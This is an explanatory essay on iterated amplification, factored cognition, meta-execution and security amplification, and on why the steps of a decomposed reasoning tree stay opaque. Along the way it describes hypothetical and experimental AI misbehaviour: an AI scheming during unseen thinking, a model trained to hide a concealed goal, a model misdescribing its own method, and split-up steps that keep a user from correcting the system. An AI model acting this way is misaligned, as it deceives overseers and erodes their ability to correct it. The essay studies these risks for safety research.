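# Hidden computation inside the steps of iterated amplification and factored cognition

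## Why splitting a task can leave every step hidden

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or grade. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, described it in a series of proposals between 2016 and 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The next version of the system then learns from the result. The method is based on a broader idea called factored cognition, which means solving a complex task through small subtasks, each done with little knowledge of the whole. Part of the appeal is that people can follow how a conclusion came about by reading the subquestions and answers. But these don't show how each answer was reached, which depends on who or what did the answering.

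In these schemes, a learned model does most of the answering. This is a neural network whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that language models develop their own strategies during training, and that these strategies are spread across billions of computations for every word the model writes. An engineer can print out every number in such a network and still not know what method it uses. A step, meaning one unit of work in a larger piece of reasoning, is opaque when people can read its input and output but cannot follow the computation in between.

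### How amplification works, and what becomes of the tree

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call the person H and the model X. H reads a question Q and asks X helpful subquestions one at a time, up to a fixed number. After X has answered them, H writes an answer A to Q. Each request to X is a subcall, with its own input and output, and the team of H plus several copies of X is called Amplifyᴴ(X). This team serves as the overseer, the person or system whose judgement supplies the training signal. X trains on the pairs (Q, A), so that it learns to give in one go the answer that H reached with help.

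At first X answers at random, and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers in turn. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second network to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. According to OpenAI's summary of the plan, the end result is a fully automated system that can solve highly composite tasks even though nobody had a direct training signal for them.

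Distillation saves computation by training one fast model to reproduce the answers a slow group of subcalls would have given. In a 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition, pointed out that a tree of helpers grows to a size of order 2ⁿ after n rounds of amplification. Distilling after each round lets the next round use no more computation than the first. But the distilled network replicates only the tree's input-output behaviour, not the individual reasoning steps, according to notes added later to the talk.

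One of the toy tasks in the 2018 paper is to find where item x ends up after a permutation σ has shuffled 64 items k times. Since σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), H can find where x is after 40 shuffles by asking where it is after 20, then asking where an item in that place goes after 20 more. In these experiments, a short program played the role of H. The trained X gives the position after 40 shuffles directly. It doesn't output the halfway position, and nothing in its training requires it to compute one. Christiano and colleagues expected the learned procedure to differ from the decomposition tree in general. They considered this a strength, because solving an interesting problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

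Amplification approximates an ideal called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Every step in HCH is a person thinking, but in the versions that someone could build, a prediction algorithm stands in for Hugh, so a learned model does every step.

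### One question, written out

Suppose someone asks "Should I take iron supplements?" and attaches a blood test and a list of medicines. A language model works through the question by making subcalls to copies of itself. The log might look like this, with invented medical content.

| Call | Called by | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the asker | Should I take iron supplements? | Yes, but ask a pharmacist about tablet B first. |
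| 2 | call 1 | Is my iron low? | Yes. |
| 3 | call 2 | What iron level does the blood test give? | 11 |
| 4 | call 2 | Is 11 below the normal range printed on the test? | Yes. |
| 5 | call 1 | Could a supplement do me harm? | Perhaps. It might interfere with tablet B. |
| 6 | call 5 | Which medicines do I take? | Tablets A and B. |
| 7 | call 5 | Does iron interfere with tablet A or tablet B? | With B only. |

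The full log is useful because it shows the questions, the answers, and which call led to which. A reader can check call 3 against the blood test, see that the "Yes" in call 2 agrees with calls 3 and 4, and trace the warning about tablet B back to call 7. If tablet B later turns out to be harmless with iron, the reader can easily tell which row to correct.

The log doesn't show how call 7 arrived at "With B only". The training text may have included a pharmacist's handbook. Perhaps the name of tablet B resembles that of another drug, or answers with a warning in them scored well during training. The row would look the same in each case. Steps higher in the tree are hidden too. In call 1 the model chose two subquestions but didn't ask why the iron is low, as a doctor might well have done. It also weighed a "yes" against a "perhaps" and came out at "yes, but", and the log records only that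 result. If a developer then distils the tree, rows 2 to 7 disappear too, leaving only the question and the recommendation.

### The worry as an argument

1. Splitting must end somewhere, in steps that nobody splits further.
2. A learned model does those steps.
3. A learned model's inputs and outputs do not reveal the computation that connects them.
4. So a readable tree does not by itself make the reasoning inspectable.

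Few people dispute premise 1. Under Christiano's post on HCH, a reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion bottoms out, since a perfect copy of a Hugh who asks the machine will also ask the machine. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and no work gets done. The scheme works only if Hugh answers the questions he can and divides the ones he can't. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* concedes the same point even for meta-execution, in which copies of an agent carry out a single decision by passing short messages. Meta-execution adds a layer of indirection, but a worker still has to choose something in the end.

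Premise 2 describes a design choice, and a designer could instead have people or ordinary code do the final steps. In the toy tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the correct answers to "primitive questions", such as where a single shuffle sends an item, come straight from the data, with no model involved. This has limited benefit because training performs only one level of splitting at a time. X therefore answers the question about 20 shuffles in one go, well above the level where the look-ups begin. Replacing models with people still leaves the steps opaque, though in a different way. Ought wrote of its human worker that "her brain is a black box to us". But readers know from long experience what sort of mistakes people make and what motives they have, and they lack that experience with a network.

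Researchers can also challenge premise 3 by collecting evidence beyond the input and output. They can examine the network's internals or have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Current language models routinely write out their reasoning, but whether the text reflects the actual computation is a separate question.

Many replies accept all three premises but dispute what follows from the conclusion. A person can rely on a step without seeing its computation if the step is too small to do much damage, if tests have covered every input it could receive, or if another step would catch a bad answer. The argument shows that the log is not enough to inspect the reasoning, but the reasoning could still be good, and there could be other ways to check it.

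### Byrnes and the cheaper lidar

In July 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrated the worry with a short example about process supervision, which means giving feedback on the steps of reasoning and not only on the final result. Ought had promoted process supervision as a safer way to build AI. Byrnes imagined a developer who tells an AI to find a way to make less expensive lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. The AI does some thinking, then prints that step 1 is to list the technical approaches and the cost of their parts. It does some more thinking, then prints that step 1.1 is to go through every paper and patent on the subject and group them by approach. Auditors occasionally pull a printout, judge its quality, and use that judgment to train the AI.

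According to the pitch as Byrnes first understood it, observers always know what the AI is doing, because it is doing whatever it last printed. Byrnes answered that the printouts form a process only if one looks at nothing else. Each one results from a stretch of thinking that nobody saw, so he considered calling the whole thing "process-based" to be "almost a shell game". Nothing in the set-up forces the AI to spend the second stretch of thinking on step 1. It could spend it on a scheme to get onto the internet, and print whatever text served the scheme. Byrnes wanted a plan for ensuring that the printouts match the thinking, and he saw only a hope that they would.

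The lidar AI has one disadvantage compared with the iron tree. It is a single worker, so its unseen thinking can build up from one printout to the next. Each row of the iron log starts fresh from its own question, and only readable text passes between rows. Ought designed its experiments around this property, using separate workers with short time limits so that no unobserved state could accumulate. Factoring therefore does limit hidden computation, by confining it to the inside of each step.

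While testing a pitch, Byrnes found that he had misunderstood process supervision. He had assumed that it must implicitly depend on limiting how much unseen processing goes into each step. After a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who had recommended the approach, he described a version that allows any amount of unseen processing. The AI may brainstorm for five hours without any human being able to see its work, provided it has no access to the internet or to people during that time. It then proposes a step, which auditors judge before anyone carries it out. The training signal reaches back only to the end of the previous step. The AI is therefore never rewarded for what its actions brought about in the world, so training cannot reinforce a small, unnoticed attempt to gain money or influence that happened to succeed.

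Byrnes accepted that this deals with that particular danger but doubted that it does much else. During a long brainstorm, an AI could still develop plans that extend beyond the next audit, and auditors who know the project less well than the AI will struggle to tell the one useful proposal from a thousand similar ones.

### Three things "hidden" can mean

Sometimes a step hides a skill the model cannot explain. Anthropic looked at how its model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. Claude uses two parallel paths: one estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the one, the schoolbook method. The answer is correct, but the explanation is not evidence of how Claude reached it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations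 but had to learn to do them by itself. People have the same trouble. Ought noted that someone weighing a politician's claim seems to use rules of thumb that are hard to put into words.

An error nobody notices does more harm, and it can arise without any unusual mechanism. Suppose the blood test in the iron example is four years old. Call 3 returns the right figure, call 4 compares it correctly, and call 2 draws the right conclusion from both, but the recommendation is still unfounded. Ought describes this problem more generally in large trees, where every worker does something locally sensible and nobody sees the big picture. An error can also occur within a single step. If the model has confused tablet B with a similarly named drug, "With B only" looks exactly as it would if it were true.

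The most serious case is an aim that nobody intended the model to have. A model could lean slightly, in each of several calls, toward answers that end with the asker buying a supplement, and every single answer might be defensible. Anthropic reported on a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a concealed goal, which was to cater to the biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. It tended not to reveal the goal when asked directly, yet the researchers found signs of it inside the network. The experiment is good evidence that questioning can fail to reveal an aim, but it doesn't show how often such aims arise by accident, because the researchers trained this one in deliberately.

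### Four remedies

The same four measures recur in proposals for dealing with opaque steps: making the step small, testing it on all the inputs it can receive, checking its answer with other steps, and examining the model's internals.

A small step leaves little room for hidden computation. Call 4, for example, compares a number with a range, and it is hard to see how a plot would fit in that. But some tasks need exponentially many small steps. Ought observed that in such tasks, a model that takes over 90 per cent of the work still leaves an impossible amount, so it has to take over whole subtrees. Answering for a whole subtree is a large step again. Byrnes said that if each step allowed only a little unseen processing, he would no longer worry about treachery, but he also wouldn't expect the AI to get much useful work done.

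Small steps may also have the advantage of few possible inputs. If call 4 only compared two whole numbers from 0 to 999, there would be a million pairs, and a computer could test every one. How the model does the comparison would then hardly matter. Call 7 takes the names of medicines in free text, and no list could cover everything people might type, so a developer can test only a sample. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the risk this leaves, which is that a model may perform well across its training and still behave unacceptably on some input.

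Checking an answer with other steps works even when nobody can list the inputs. Christiano and colleagues built such checks into a task about finding the shortest route through a network of one-way links. To get the distance from x to y, the program playing H queries X for the first stop on the way, then looks up in the data whether that stop is next to x. If it is not, H returns a question mark. When the question is which stop comes first, H collects two candidates and discards any that is not next to x. If both remain, it requests further distances and keeps the closer one. H can thus catch X's bad answers without anyone knowing why X gave them. These checks are best suited to haphazard errors. They are weaker against an unintended aim when the checker is another copy of the same model, because training would have given every copy the same aim. Looking up the answer in the data avoids that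 weakness, but few real questions come with a table of correct answers.

The remaining option is to examine the model's internals, which is the work of a field called interpretability. Anthropic's work on addition and on the concealed goal belongs to this field. In 2025 Anthropic reported that even for a prompt of only tens of words, people needed a few hours to understand what its tools found, and the tools recovered only a fraction of the computation. Since then, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a class of a language model's own neurons can describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are extra networks that researchers train to break the model's activity into more readable parts. They used this finding to trace circuits directly through the neurons. Axios nonetheless reported in September 2026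 that every leading lab has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, and that the companies do not fully understand it. Distillation makes progress in interpretability more important, because a distilled model has no intermediate answers to check. As early as 2018, Ought expected that copying a tree's answers would not be enough, and that the overseer would probably need some way to reason about the internals of the fast model that replaces the tree.

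## Meta-execution: a decision carried out through short messages

In the iron example, a copy of the model splits "Is my iron low?" into two subquestions, then decides internally how to combine the answers. Christiano's meta-execution scheme is meant to make that decision visible too. It uses many copies of an agent A, a program that competently pursues some set of values, to build a stronger agent called Meta(A). To make a decision, the system repeatedly queries A for the next step in the process, rather than for the decision itself, until the process reaches an answer. Christiano hoped that Meta(A) would keep A's values while being more capable and harder to trick.

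He built the scheme from two of his earlier ideas, annotated functional programming and strong HCH. The first is a form of functional programming, in which programs compute new values and never alter old ones. The second is a version of HCH in which Hugh can converse with a copy of himself instead of asking it a single question. In meta-execution, A works only on a written representation of the decision.

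### Messages, pointers and four operations

A message is text that can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. Whoever reads the message sees the text and a label for each pointer, such as [red], but not what the pointer refers to. Since the other messages can contain pointers too, a one-line message can represent something as large as a database.

The system begins by building a message that asks what should be done. In full, it reads something like "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The pointer [red] leads to everything the agent remembers, and [blue] leads to whatever has just come in, say an email. A copy of A receives this message and at first sees nothing else. It can then do any of four things:

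- look at another part of the tree by following a pointer;
- spawn a new agent and get a pointer to it;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply, which ends its own work and returns the answer to whoever asked.

After each operation the agent sees the result and chooses again. The first agent's reply specifies what the whole system should do.

That reply is still a message, which may point to a large tree of other messages, and a computer can't act on it directly. The system therefore asks "What string should the agent output?" and, once it has the answer, "What state should the agent end up in?" To extract the string, it asks for the first character and then for the rest of the string. It converts each character to its numerical code and finds the number by asking questions such as whether it is zero and whether it is even or odd. Everything can be reduced to yes/no questions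 this way. If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", the system asks again. The new state doesn't need to be decoded, because a state is itself a message.

A budget keeps the process finite. In Christiano's example, the first agent gets 10⁹ operations, and each look or message sent uses one. An agent that asks a question must send part of its budget with it, and the recipient may return what it doesn't use. An agent with no budget left must reply immediately, though it may send an error message to explain why it ran out and ask for more.

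### Finding the smallest number in a list

Suppose we want to find the smallest of the numbers 8, 3 and 5. The pointers [a], [b] and [c] lead to the three numbers. [L1] leads to the whole list, [L2] to the list without its first item, and [L3] to the last item alone. An agent P receives the message "What is the smallest element of [L1]?" The labels stay the same throughout to make the log easier to follow.

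| Row | Agent | Operation | Text seen or sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | looks at [L1] | the list with first element [a] and remaining elements [L2] |
| 2 | P | spawns Q and sends it a message | What is the smallest element of [L2]? |
| 3 | Q | looks at [L2] | the list with first element [b] and remaining elements [L3] |
| 4 | Q | spawns R and sends it a message | What is the smallest element of [L3]? |
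| 5 | R | looks at [L3] | the list with [c] as its only element |
| 6 | R | replies to Q | [c] |
| 7 | Q | spawns S and sends it a message | Which is smaller, [b] or [c]? |
| 8 | S | looks at [b] | 3 |
| 9 | S | looks at [c] | 5 |
| 10 | S | replies to Q | [b] |
| 11 | Q | replies to P | [b] |
| 12 | P | spawns T and sends it a message | Which is smaller, [a] or [b]? |
| 13 | T | looks at [a] | 8 |
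| 14 | T | looks at [b] | 3 |
| 15 | T | replies to P | [b] |
| 16 | P | replies | [b] |

No agent sees the whole list. S and T see two numbers each, and P, Q and R see none. In Christiano's version, the question also includes a pointer to an agent that does the comparing, so the same steps could find the cheapest flight or the earliest letter.

P, Q, R and S take five looks in total, and T takes two. These seven looks and the four messages that ask for a reply bring the whole task to 11 operations. The same method needs 5n − 4 operations for a list of n items, so a budget of 10⁹ operations would be enough for about 200 million items.

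### Why nothing ever changes

Messages and agents in this scheme are immutable, so nobody can change them once they exist. When P questions Q, the original Q stays the same, and P gets back a pointer to a new version that remembers the question and the reply. Ought describes the same arrangement and traces it to strong HCH. A person can send follow-up messages to any version of an agent, as often as she likes. This works for software, which a computer can copy and store, but Ought lists it as a problem that humans are not data structures of this kind.

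Many designs could carry out the same computations, but Christiano thought there was little room to depart from a functional one once the aim was to preserve A's values. Suppose a stored list holds the prices 8, 3 and 5 in order of date, and one agent finds the smallest by rearranging the list as 3, 5, 8. Another agent that later follows [L1] to find the oldest price will get 3 instead of 8. Each agent did its own task correctly, but they had no shared rule about who may change the list. Ordinary programs rely on such rules, which differ from program to program, and A would need to know them all from the start.

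If nothing ever changes, A only has to return a good answer to the question in front of it. It doesn't have to account for how other agents will use some shared memory later. But A must already have a notion of what makes an answer "accurate" and "helpful", and Christiano relied on an implicit notion of both. Suppose [b] is "3 pounds" and [c] is "5 dollars". S could compare the bare numbers, convert the currencies, or point out that the units differ. The most helpful reply depends on P's goal, but S receives only its own question. If A is a learned model, its notion of helpfulness is stored somewhere in the network and isn't stated in any message. Every copy of A shares that notion, so a flaw in it can recur throughout the tree.

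### What a complete log leaves out

The log shows that T saw 8 and 3 and chose 3, but not how T compared them. With numbers this hardly matters, because the reader can redo the comparison. The choice of operation is harder to check. P could have cut the list in half or followed all the pointers itself, and no row records why it did neither. For three numbers, any of these methods works. When the question is how to respond to an email, the choice of what to look at next can determine the outcome. An agent that never looks at the sender's address won't notice a forgery, and the log records only what the agent did look at.

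Because the system can keep every version of every agent, an inspector could take T as it stood before row 13, change the 8 to a 2, and see whether the reply changes. They could also ask the version of T that has just replied why it chose [b]. But that explanation would be another message from the same network, and like Claude's account of carrying the one, it could describe a method the network didn't use.

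Real logs would also be far too long to read. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, asked Christiano to show how amplification would work out the meaning of a 20-word sentence. In Christiano's method, agents try every way of cutting the sentence into two phrases. For each cut, they ask for the likely meanings of both phrases, then what each pair of meanings could mean together and how plausible that is. A sentence of 20 words has 19 cuts, and each phrase needs cutting in turn. If no agent reused another's work, they would ask 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, questions about phrases alone, which is more than the whole budget in Christiano's example. Reuse would greatly reduce that number because the sentence contains only 210 different phrases, but the agents would still have to weigh the combinations of meanings.

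Dai then asked what happens when the system picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous sentence. Two large subtrees would have estimated how likely each meaning was, and the mistake could be anywhere in them. A programmer debugging translation software can use their feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result makes sense. Dai didn't see how meta-execution could check its own intermediate results this way.

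Another participant suggested starting from the corrected answer and asking, at each call, how the answers below it would have to change. Neural network training similarly passes errors backwards through the network. Dai objected that the fault might lie in the call itself, and that several changes below it might each account for the error. The reply was that one could adjust all the inputs and correct any new problems in the next round. This might repair the system, but someone must first know the right answer, and a successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake.

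Distillation makes inspection harder again. Christiano planned to compress large trees of messages into a form that a fast model could act on, and unpack them when an overseer needed to supervise the model. The overseer could then read the material the model was working with, but not see what the model did with it.

### A program that no agent understands

In 2018 Christiano offered prizes for the best arguments that his approach to AI safety was doomed. One of the winners, Eric Langlois, argued that small inputs might protect each agent from a message written to corrupt it but still leave the whole system vulnerable. He reasoned that meta-execution appears to be Turing complete, meaning it can run any program given suitable agents and enough time and memory.

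A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table of rules. Langlois suggested keeping the tape behind one pointer and the position of the head behind another. An agent could then look up the current symbol, find the matching rule, and reply with pointers to the new tape and the new position. Each move would look as harmless as row 8 of the list example. No agent would need to know what program was running, and a person could follow every row of the log without finding out.

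Making the steps smaller doesn't remove the problem here, which lies in how they add up. Each agent could do the work of a single logic gate, the basic component of a digital circuit, so that every step would be trivial to check, and the circuit could still compute anything. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared amplification to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

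Langlois accepted that a particular agent needn't run whatever program its input describes, since it could treat the description of a Turing machine as a text to discuss. But he suspected that any agent useful for general questions would be Turing complete, because computer systems so easily become Turing complete by accident. He pointed to return-oriented programming, an attack in which a hacker strings together fragments of code that a program already contains. An operation budget limits how long a hostile program can run, but Langlois didn't think that solved the problem, because a program can do a great deal of harm in a billion operations.

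William Saunders, another participant, added that designers might have to accept this weakness and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find or seldom work. In that case, agents that each see a small part of the input may be worse at recognising an attack than one agent that sees it all.

Agents that can converse and pass pointers can carry out any computation, so the shape of the tree doesn't limit what the group can work out. Giving up this Turing completeness might make the scheme safer, but it would also restrict what the agents can compute, and they might be unable to do the reasoning that Christiano wanted from the scheme.

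Christiano awarded Langlois $3,000 and described the argument as an intuition pump for why the problem is likely to be harder than people might think. *Universality and security amplification* comes closest to answering it. There he grants that a group can fail to be corrigible even if every member is. He uses "corrigible" to mean honest and cooperative toward the person served, and helpful in correcting mistakes. He worried that the group might favour certain patterns of behaviour as they spread through it, and that these could become powerful agents with their own aims. He thought that applying the same protections to groups as to individuals would probably deal with this, but he lacked the tools to analyse it.

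In another of his examples, which involves no attacker, an agent asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a representation of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions sound sensible, but together they can produce a system that pursues its estimate of the user's values even when the user tries to correct it. In a discussion with Dai, Christiano said that an agent planning from those values should notice if a step involves making sure that a "meddlesome human" can't stop it, and should see that the step is bad. That would work if the agent recognizes what the step does. But if the step is split among several agents, one of them might receive only a request to change a password that doesn't mention the human.

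### Christiano's later verdict

In an October 2016 essay, Christiano called meta-execution a plausible way to make harmful inputs harder to find, although he thought the largest uncertainty was whether it could work at all. He had spent part of a summer trying it in a programming project called dwimmer, which made him more optimistic. He later added a note to the essay saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

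The note gives no reason. A possible but weak explanation for so flat a verdict is that some abilities can't be broken into small questions. *Universality and security amplification* explains that a person who has learned to translate from examples may be able to access that knowledge only by translating. The explanation is weak because Christiano had already proposed to keep splitting such tasks and accept worse translations, even if the system could end up doing no more than recommending a dictionary.

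The example about the user's values fits the words "on its own" better, though this is a guess about Christiano's reasons, because he didn't connect the two himself. He wrote that avoiding this kind of failure would take more than sensible people answering each question sensibly. They would also need to understand which kinds of optimisation make a system resist correction. Meta-execution doesn't supply that understanding, and he expected it to come from further theoretical work.

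A reader of the essay later searched the forum LessWrong for meta-execution and security amplification, and found one passing reference in three years. The reader asked why people had stopped discussing them. Another commenter answered that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of many well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

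## Security amplification: steps too small to attack

An agent in one of these trees can fail by chance, or because something in its input reliably makes it fail. Suppose three advisers each give a bad answer 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and the majority decides. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them fail, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. But suppose the advisers are three copies of one learned model, which always gets the same 1 per cent of questions wrong. All three copies give the same bad answer to those questions, so the vote still fails 1 per cent of the time.

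Christiano distinguishes reliability amplification, which combines agents so that random failures become rarer, from security amplification, which combines them so that inputs that make them fail become harder to find. In *Universality and security amplification* he uses himself as the example. If he had an urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million, a group of his copies could outvote the one with the urge. But if a clever argument could talk him into sabotaging the group, showing it to ten copies would persuade all ten.

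### Voting against bad luck

Amplification needs protection from random failures because it creates more chances for them. A decision that rests on ten calls, each with a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the result, goes wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy in which three agents talk for a while and then each propose an action. They then vote, approving as many proposals as they like, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each agent is bad with a small probability ε, the chance that two are bad is of order ε², which is small enough to ignore. With one bad agent, the scheme helps as long as the two good ones are better than chance at recognising a good proposal.

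Engineers have long run important computations three times and taken the majority result. Majority voting is harder to use with advisers, because good advisers can disagree, whereas correct runs of a program all give the same result. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents choose among the hundred at random and can't agree on which are good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1 per cent. Long plans are harder still, because three good agents may have three different plans. Once the group follows one plan, the other two agents can't take over if the agent who made it fails, unless all three have worked out a shared plan first. An agent much cleverer than the other two could also steer the vote.

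The scheme assumes that a good agent is good on every input. A reader asked whether it relied on independent results, since three identical agents would be no better than one. Christiano agreed, and pointed to security amplification as the problem that covers agents that fail on some inputs. If an agent fails on a question more often than not, voting makes failure more likely. For example, if three agents each fail independently 60 per cent of the time, the majority fails 65 per cent of the time.

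### Making an attack harder to find

Christiano measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an attack, meaning an input that makes the agent behave badly. He prefers this to counting the bad inputs, because an input that takes exponentially long to find won't turn up in practice. Each round of security amplification should therefore multiply the difficulty. If every round doubles the time an attacker needs, thirty rounds turn a one-day search into one of about three million years, whereas adding a day per round would lengthen it by only a month.

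The method also has to work without anyone discovering what the weaknesses are, because an agent can't see its own blind spots and the attackers may be smarter than the designers. Christiano's candidate was meta-execution, in which an agent sees only short messages and decides which pointers to follow. The messages an agent sees depend partly on the outside input and partly on the choices of other copies of the agent, which try not to create messages they would handle badly. An attacker controls the input but also has to overcome those choices. Christiano tried the idea on three imagined weaknesses.

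### A magic phrase

Suppose an agent fails badly whenever it meets the phrase "not playing solitaire". In a harder version, it fails if it merely thinks of the phrase. An agent that reads letter by letter might get as far as "not playing so", wonder how the phrase continues, and fail before reaching the end.

Under meta-execution, a group of agents can understand the sentence without any one of them seeing all three words. One agent receives a message about the sentence, with its words hidden behind a pointer. Other copies of the agent each look at a single word and answer questions about it. Further copies combine these answers to work out that someone lacks a property, that the property is doing a certain activity, and that the activity is a card game.

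The agents also write messages, and one of these could contain the phrase. They can't avoid it deliberately because they don't know what it is. Christiano suggests that they vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't count on any particular unusual phrase. The attacker then has to engineer a situation in which the agents are likely to produce the phrase, which seems considerably harder. The phrase may still appear by accident over a long computation, but voting can deal with that.

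This works only if the trigger phrase is rare. If it were "one more", the agents would come across it constantly, and Christiano would not try to secure an agent that fragile. Requiring agents to withstand common phrases is reasonable for people, who do so easily. With a learned model, nobody knows in advance which phrases are triggers or how common they are.

Reading word by word is also slow, so Christiano spreads the work over several rounds. The group splits a thousand-word message into sentences and gives each agent a whole sentence. Those agents have learned from an earlier group, which split sentences into words.

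### An argument that should not convince

Splitting up the words does not protect against an argument that misleads through its reasoning. Christiano assumed that people judge each other's arguments well enough that hearing them tends to make their beliefs more accurate. But a far more capable intelligence might find arguments that could convince a person of almost anything.

To resist them, the group would have to evaluate an argument without taking it in as a whole. An agent asked, for example, "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" would have to find a procedure for answering rather than open all the pointers and rely on gut feeling. Christiano believed that such procedures exist and can be somewhat more accurate than gut feeling. He regarded this as an empirical question, which researchers could test without waiting for powerful AI because people can play the agents.

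He also suggested a test for the result, under which an evaluation is faulty if a person who fully understood how they came to be persuaded would not think they should have been. A bad argument may still seem convincing after the person has looked through an outline of the steps that led to the conclusion. In that case, the person may have misjudged the outline, or one of the steps may contain a trick, and the next round of amplification can split that step further.

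A misjudged outline is harder to deal with, because the misjudgment could recur at every level. An attacker might construct a convincing argument whose outline is also convincing, and so on at each level below. Christiano called this a fixed point. If one exists, no number of rounds can make an attack harder than finding that argument. He had trouble thinking of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure a fixed point would count as a flaw, since the person would endorse the reasoning at every level.

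Neither point is very reassuring. The arguments to worry about would come from something better at arguing than Christiano, so his difficulty in constructing one is weak evidence that none exist. People can also endorse bad reasons after careful reflection. Christiano thought the method was much more likely to fail earlier, because agents would be unable to evaluate arguments abstractly and would have to go back to reading them directly.

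### An intuition nobody can take apart

Christiano supposed that people might answer some questions by intuition within twenty seconds and be unable to add any detail. Such questions couldn't be split into smaller ones. Most of the answers may be sound, but a few may be badly wrong. He mentions someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on a question like that.

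In this case Christiano grants that the step may be opaque, and he doesn't propose to open it. He would change the argument around it instead, in four ways:

- put the question in many randomly varied forms, so that a quirk of one wording can't settle the matter;
- examine the question abstractly for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here;
- treat the reaction as one piece of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh;
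- collect reactions to a range of similar questions and draw conclusions from all of them together.

All of this applies to a learned model as well as to a person. In the iron example, the model answered "With B only" in call 7 without giving a reason. Someone could ask again using tablet B's chemical name, list the medicines in a different order, or ask which other drugs interfere with iron. If the model had confused tablet B with a drug of a similar name, its answer would probably change when the question used the chemical name. This would reveal the error without anyone looking inside the network. But varying the question exposes an error only if some versions of the question avoid it. If the handbook in the training text was wrong about the drug itself, every version would get the same wrong answer.

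Christiano came close to accepting this. He wrote that if an answer survives all four measures, it isn't clear on what grounds anyone would call it a vulnerability. That is a fair reply about moral intuitions, where there may be no further standard. But whether iron interferes with a medicine is a matter of fact, and a model can be consistently wrong about it. The four measures also wouldn't expose a bias toward selling supplements if every copy of the model shared it.

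### Measuring how complex a question is

Christiano's 2018 argument makes these hopes quantitative. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one person. Let k⁰ be the complexity below which nobody can split a question further. Suppose k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, and a group can split any question above k⁰ into simpler ones. The group can then keep splitting a dangerous question until every piece is below kᴬ and therefore safe. An attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one member, and a group of such groups is even harder to attack.

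To define complexity, Christiano imagines choosing a question at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. For example, he might type random characters 5 per cent of the time and ask about an event in his life 2 per cent of the time. The probability that question Q comes out is µ(Q), and its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With a base-2 logarithm, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. A long question can be simple on this measure if people often ask it, and a short string of odd characters can be complex.

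One of his strategies makes it possible to compare a subquestion with its parent. Half the time, he first draws a random question, imagines answering it, and then picks one of the subquestions that come up along the way. Suppose every question has N subquestions, and Q′ is a subquestion of Q₁, Q₂ and several others. Then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

The factor of 2 is there because he uses this strategy half the time, and the N because he picks one of N subquestions. Q′ is simpler than its parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q), which the inequality guarantees when Q has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all possible parents. This means that someone who sees only the subquestion must have less than one chance in 2N of guessing its parent.

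With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. Christiano's example is "when did [a] happen?" Its parent could be a question about whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, or one about whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If those were the only two possible parents and were equally likely, anyone could guess the right one half the time, and the guarantee would fail. With 100 equally likely parents, µ(Q′) would be at least 100/32 of each parent's probability, or about three times as high, and the subquestion would be at least 1.6 bits simpler. The pointer [a] helps hide the parent, because the Great Depression would be easy to guess if the subquestion named the Wall Street crash of 1929.

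The condition makes each worker safer by keeping it ignorant of what its answer is for, but a worker that can't guess the purpose of a request also can't object to it.

Christiano was certain that this wasn't the right definition and expected someone to find a better one. The inequality leaves out some things that would help his argument, such as the chance of drawing a simple subquestion without going through a parent. The assumption that agents can split every question above k⁰ in this way is harder to defend, because some questions make little sense without their context, and that context reveals the parent question.

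### How many questions can anyone test?

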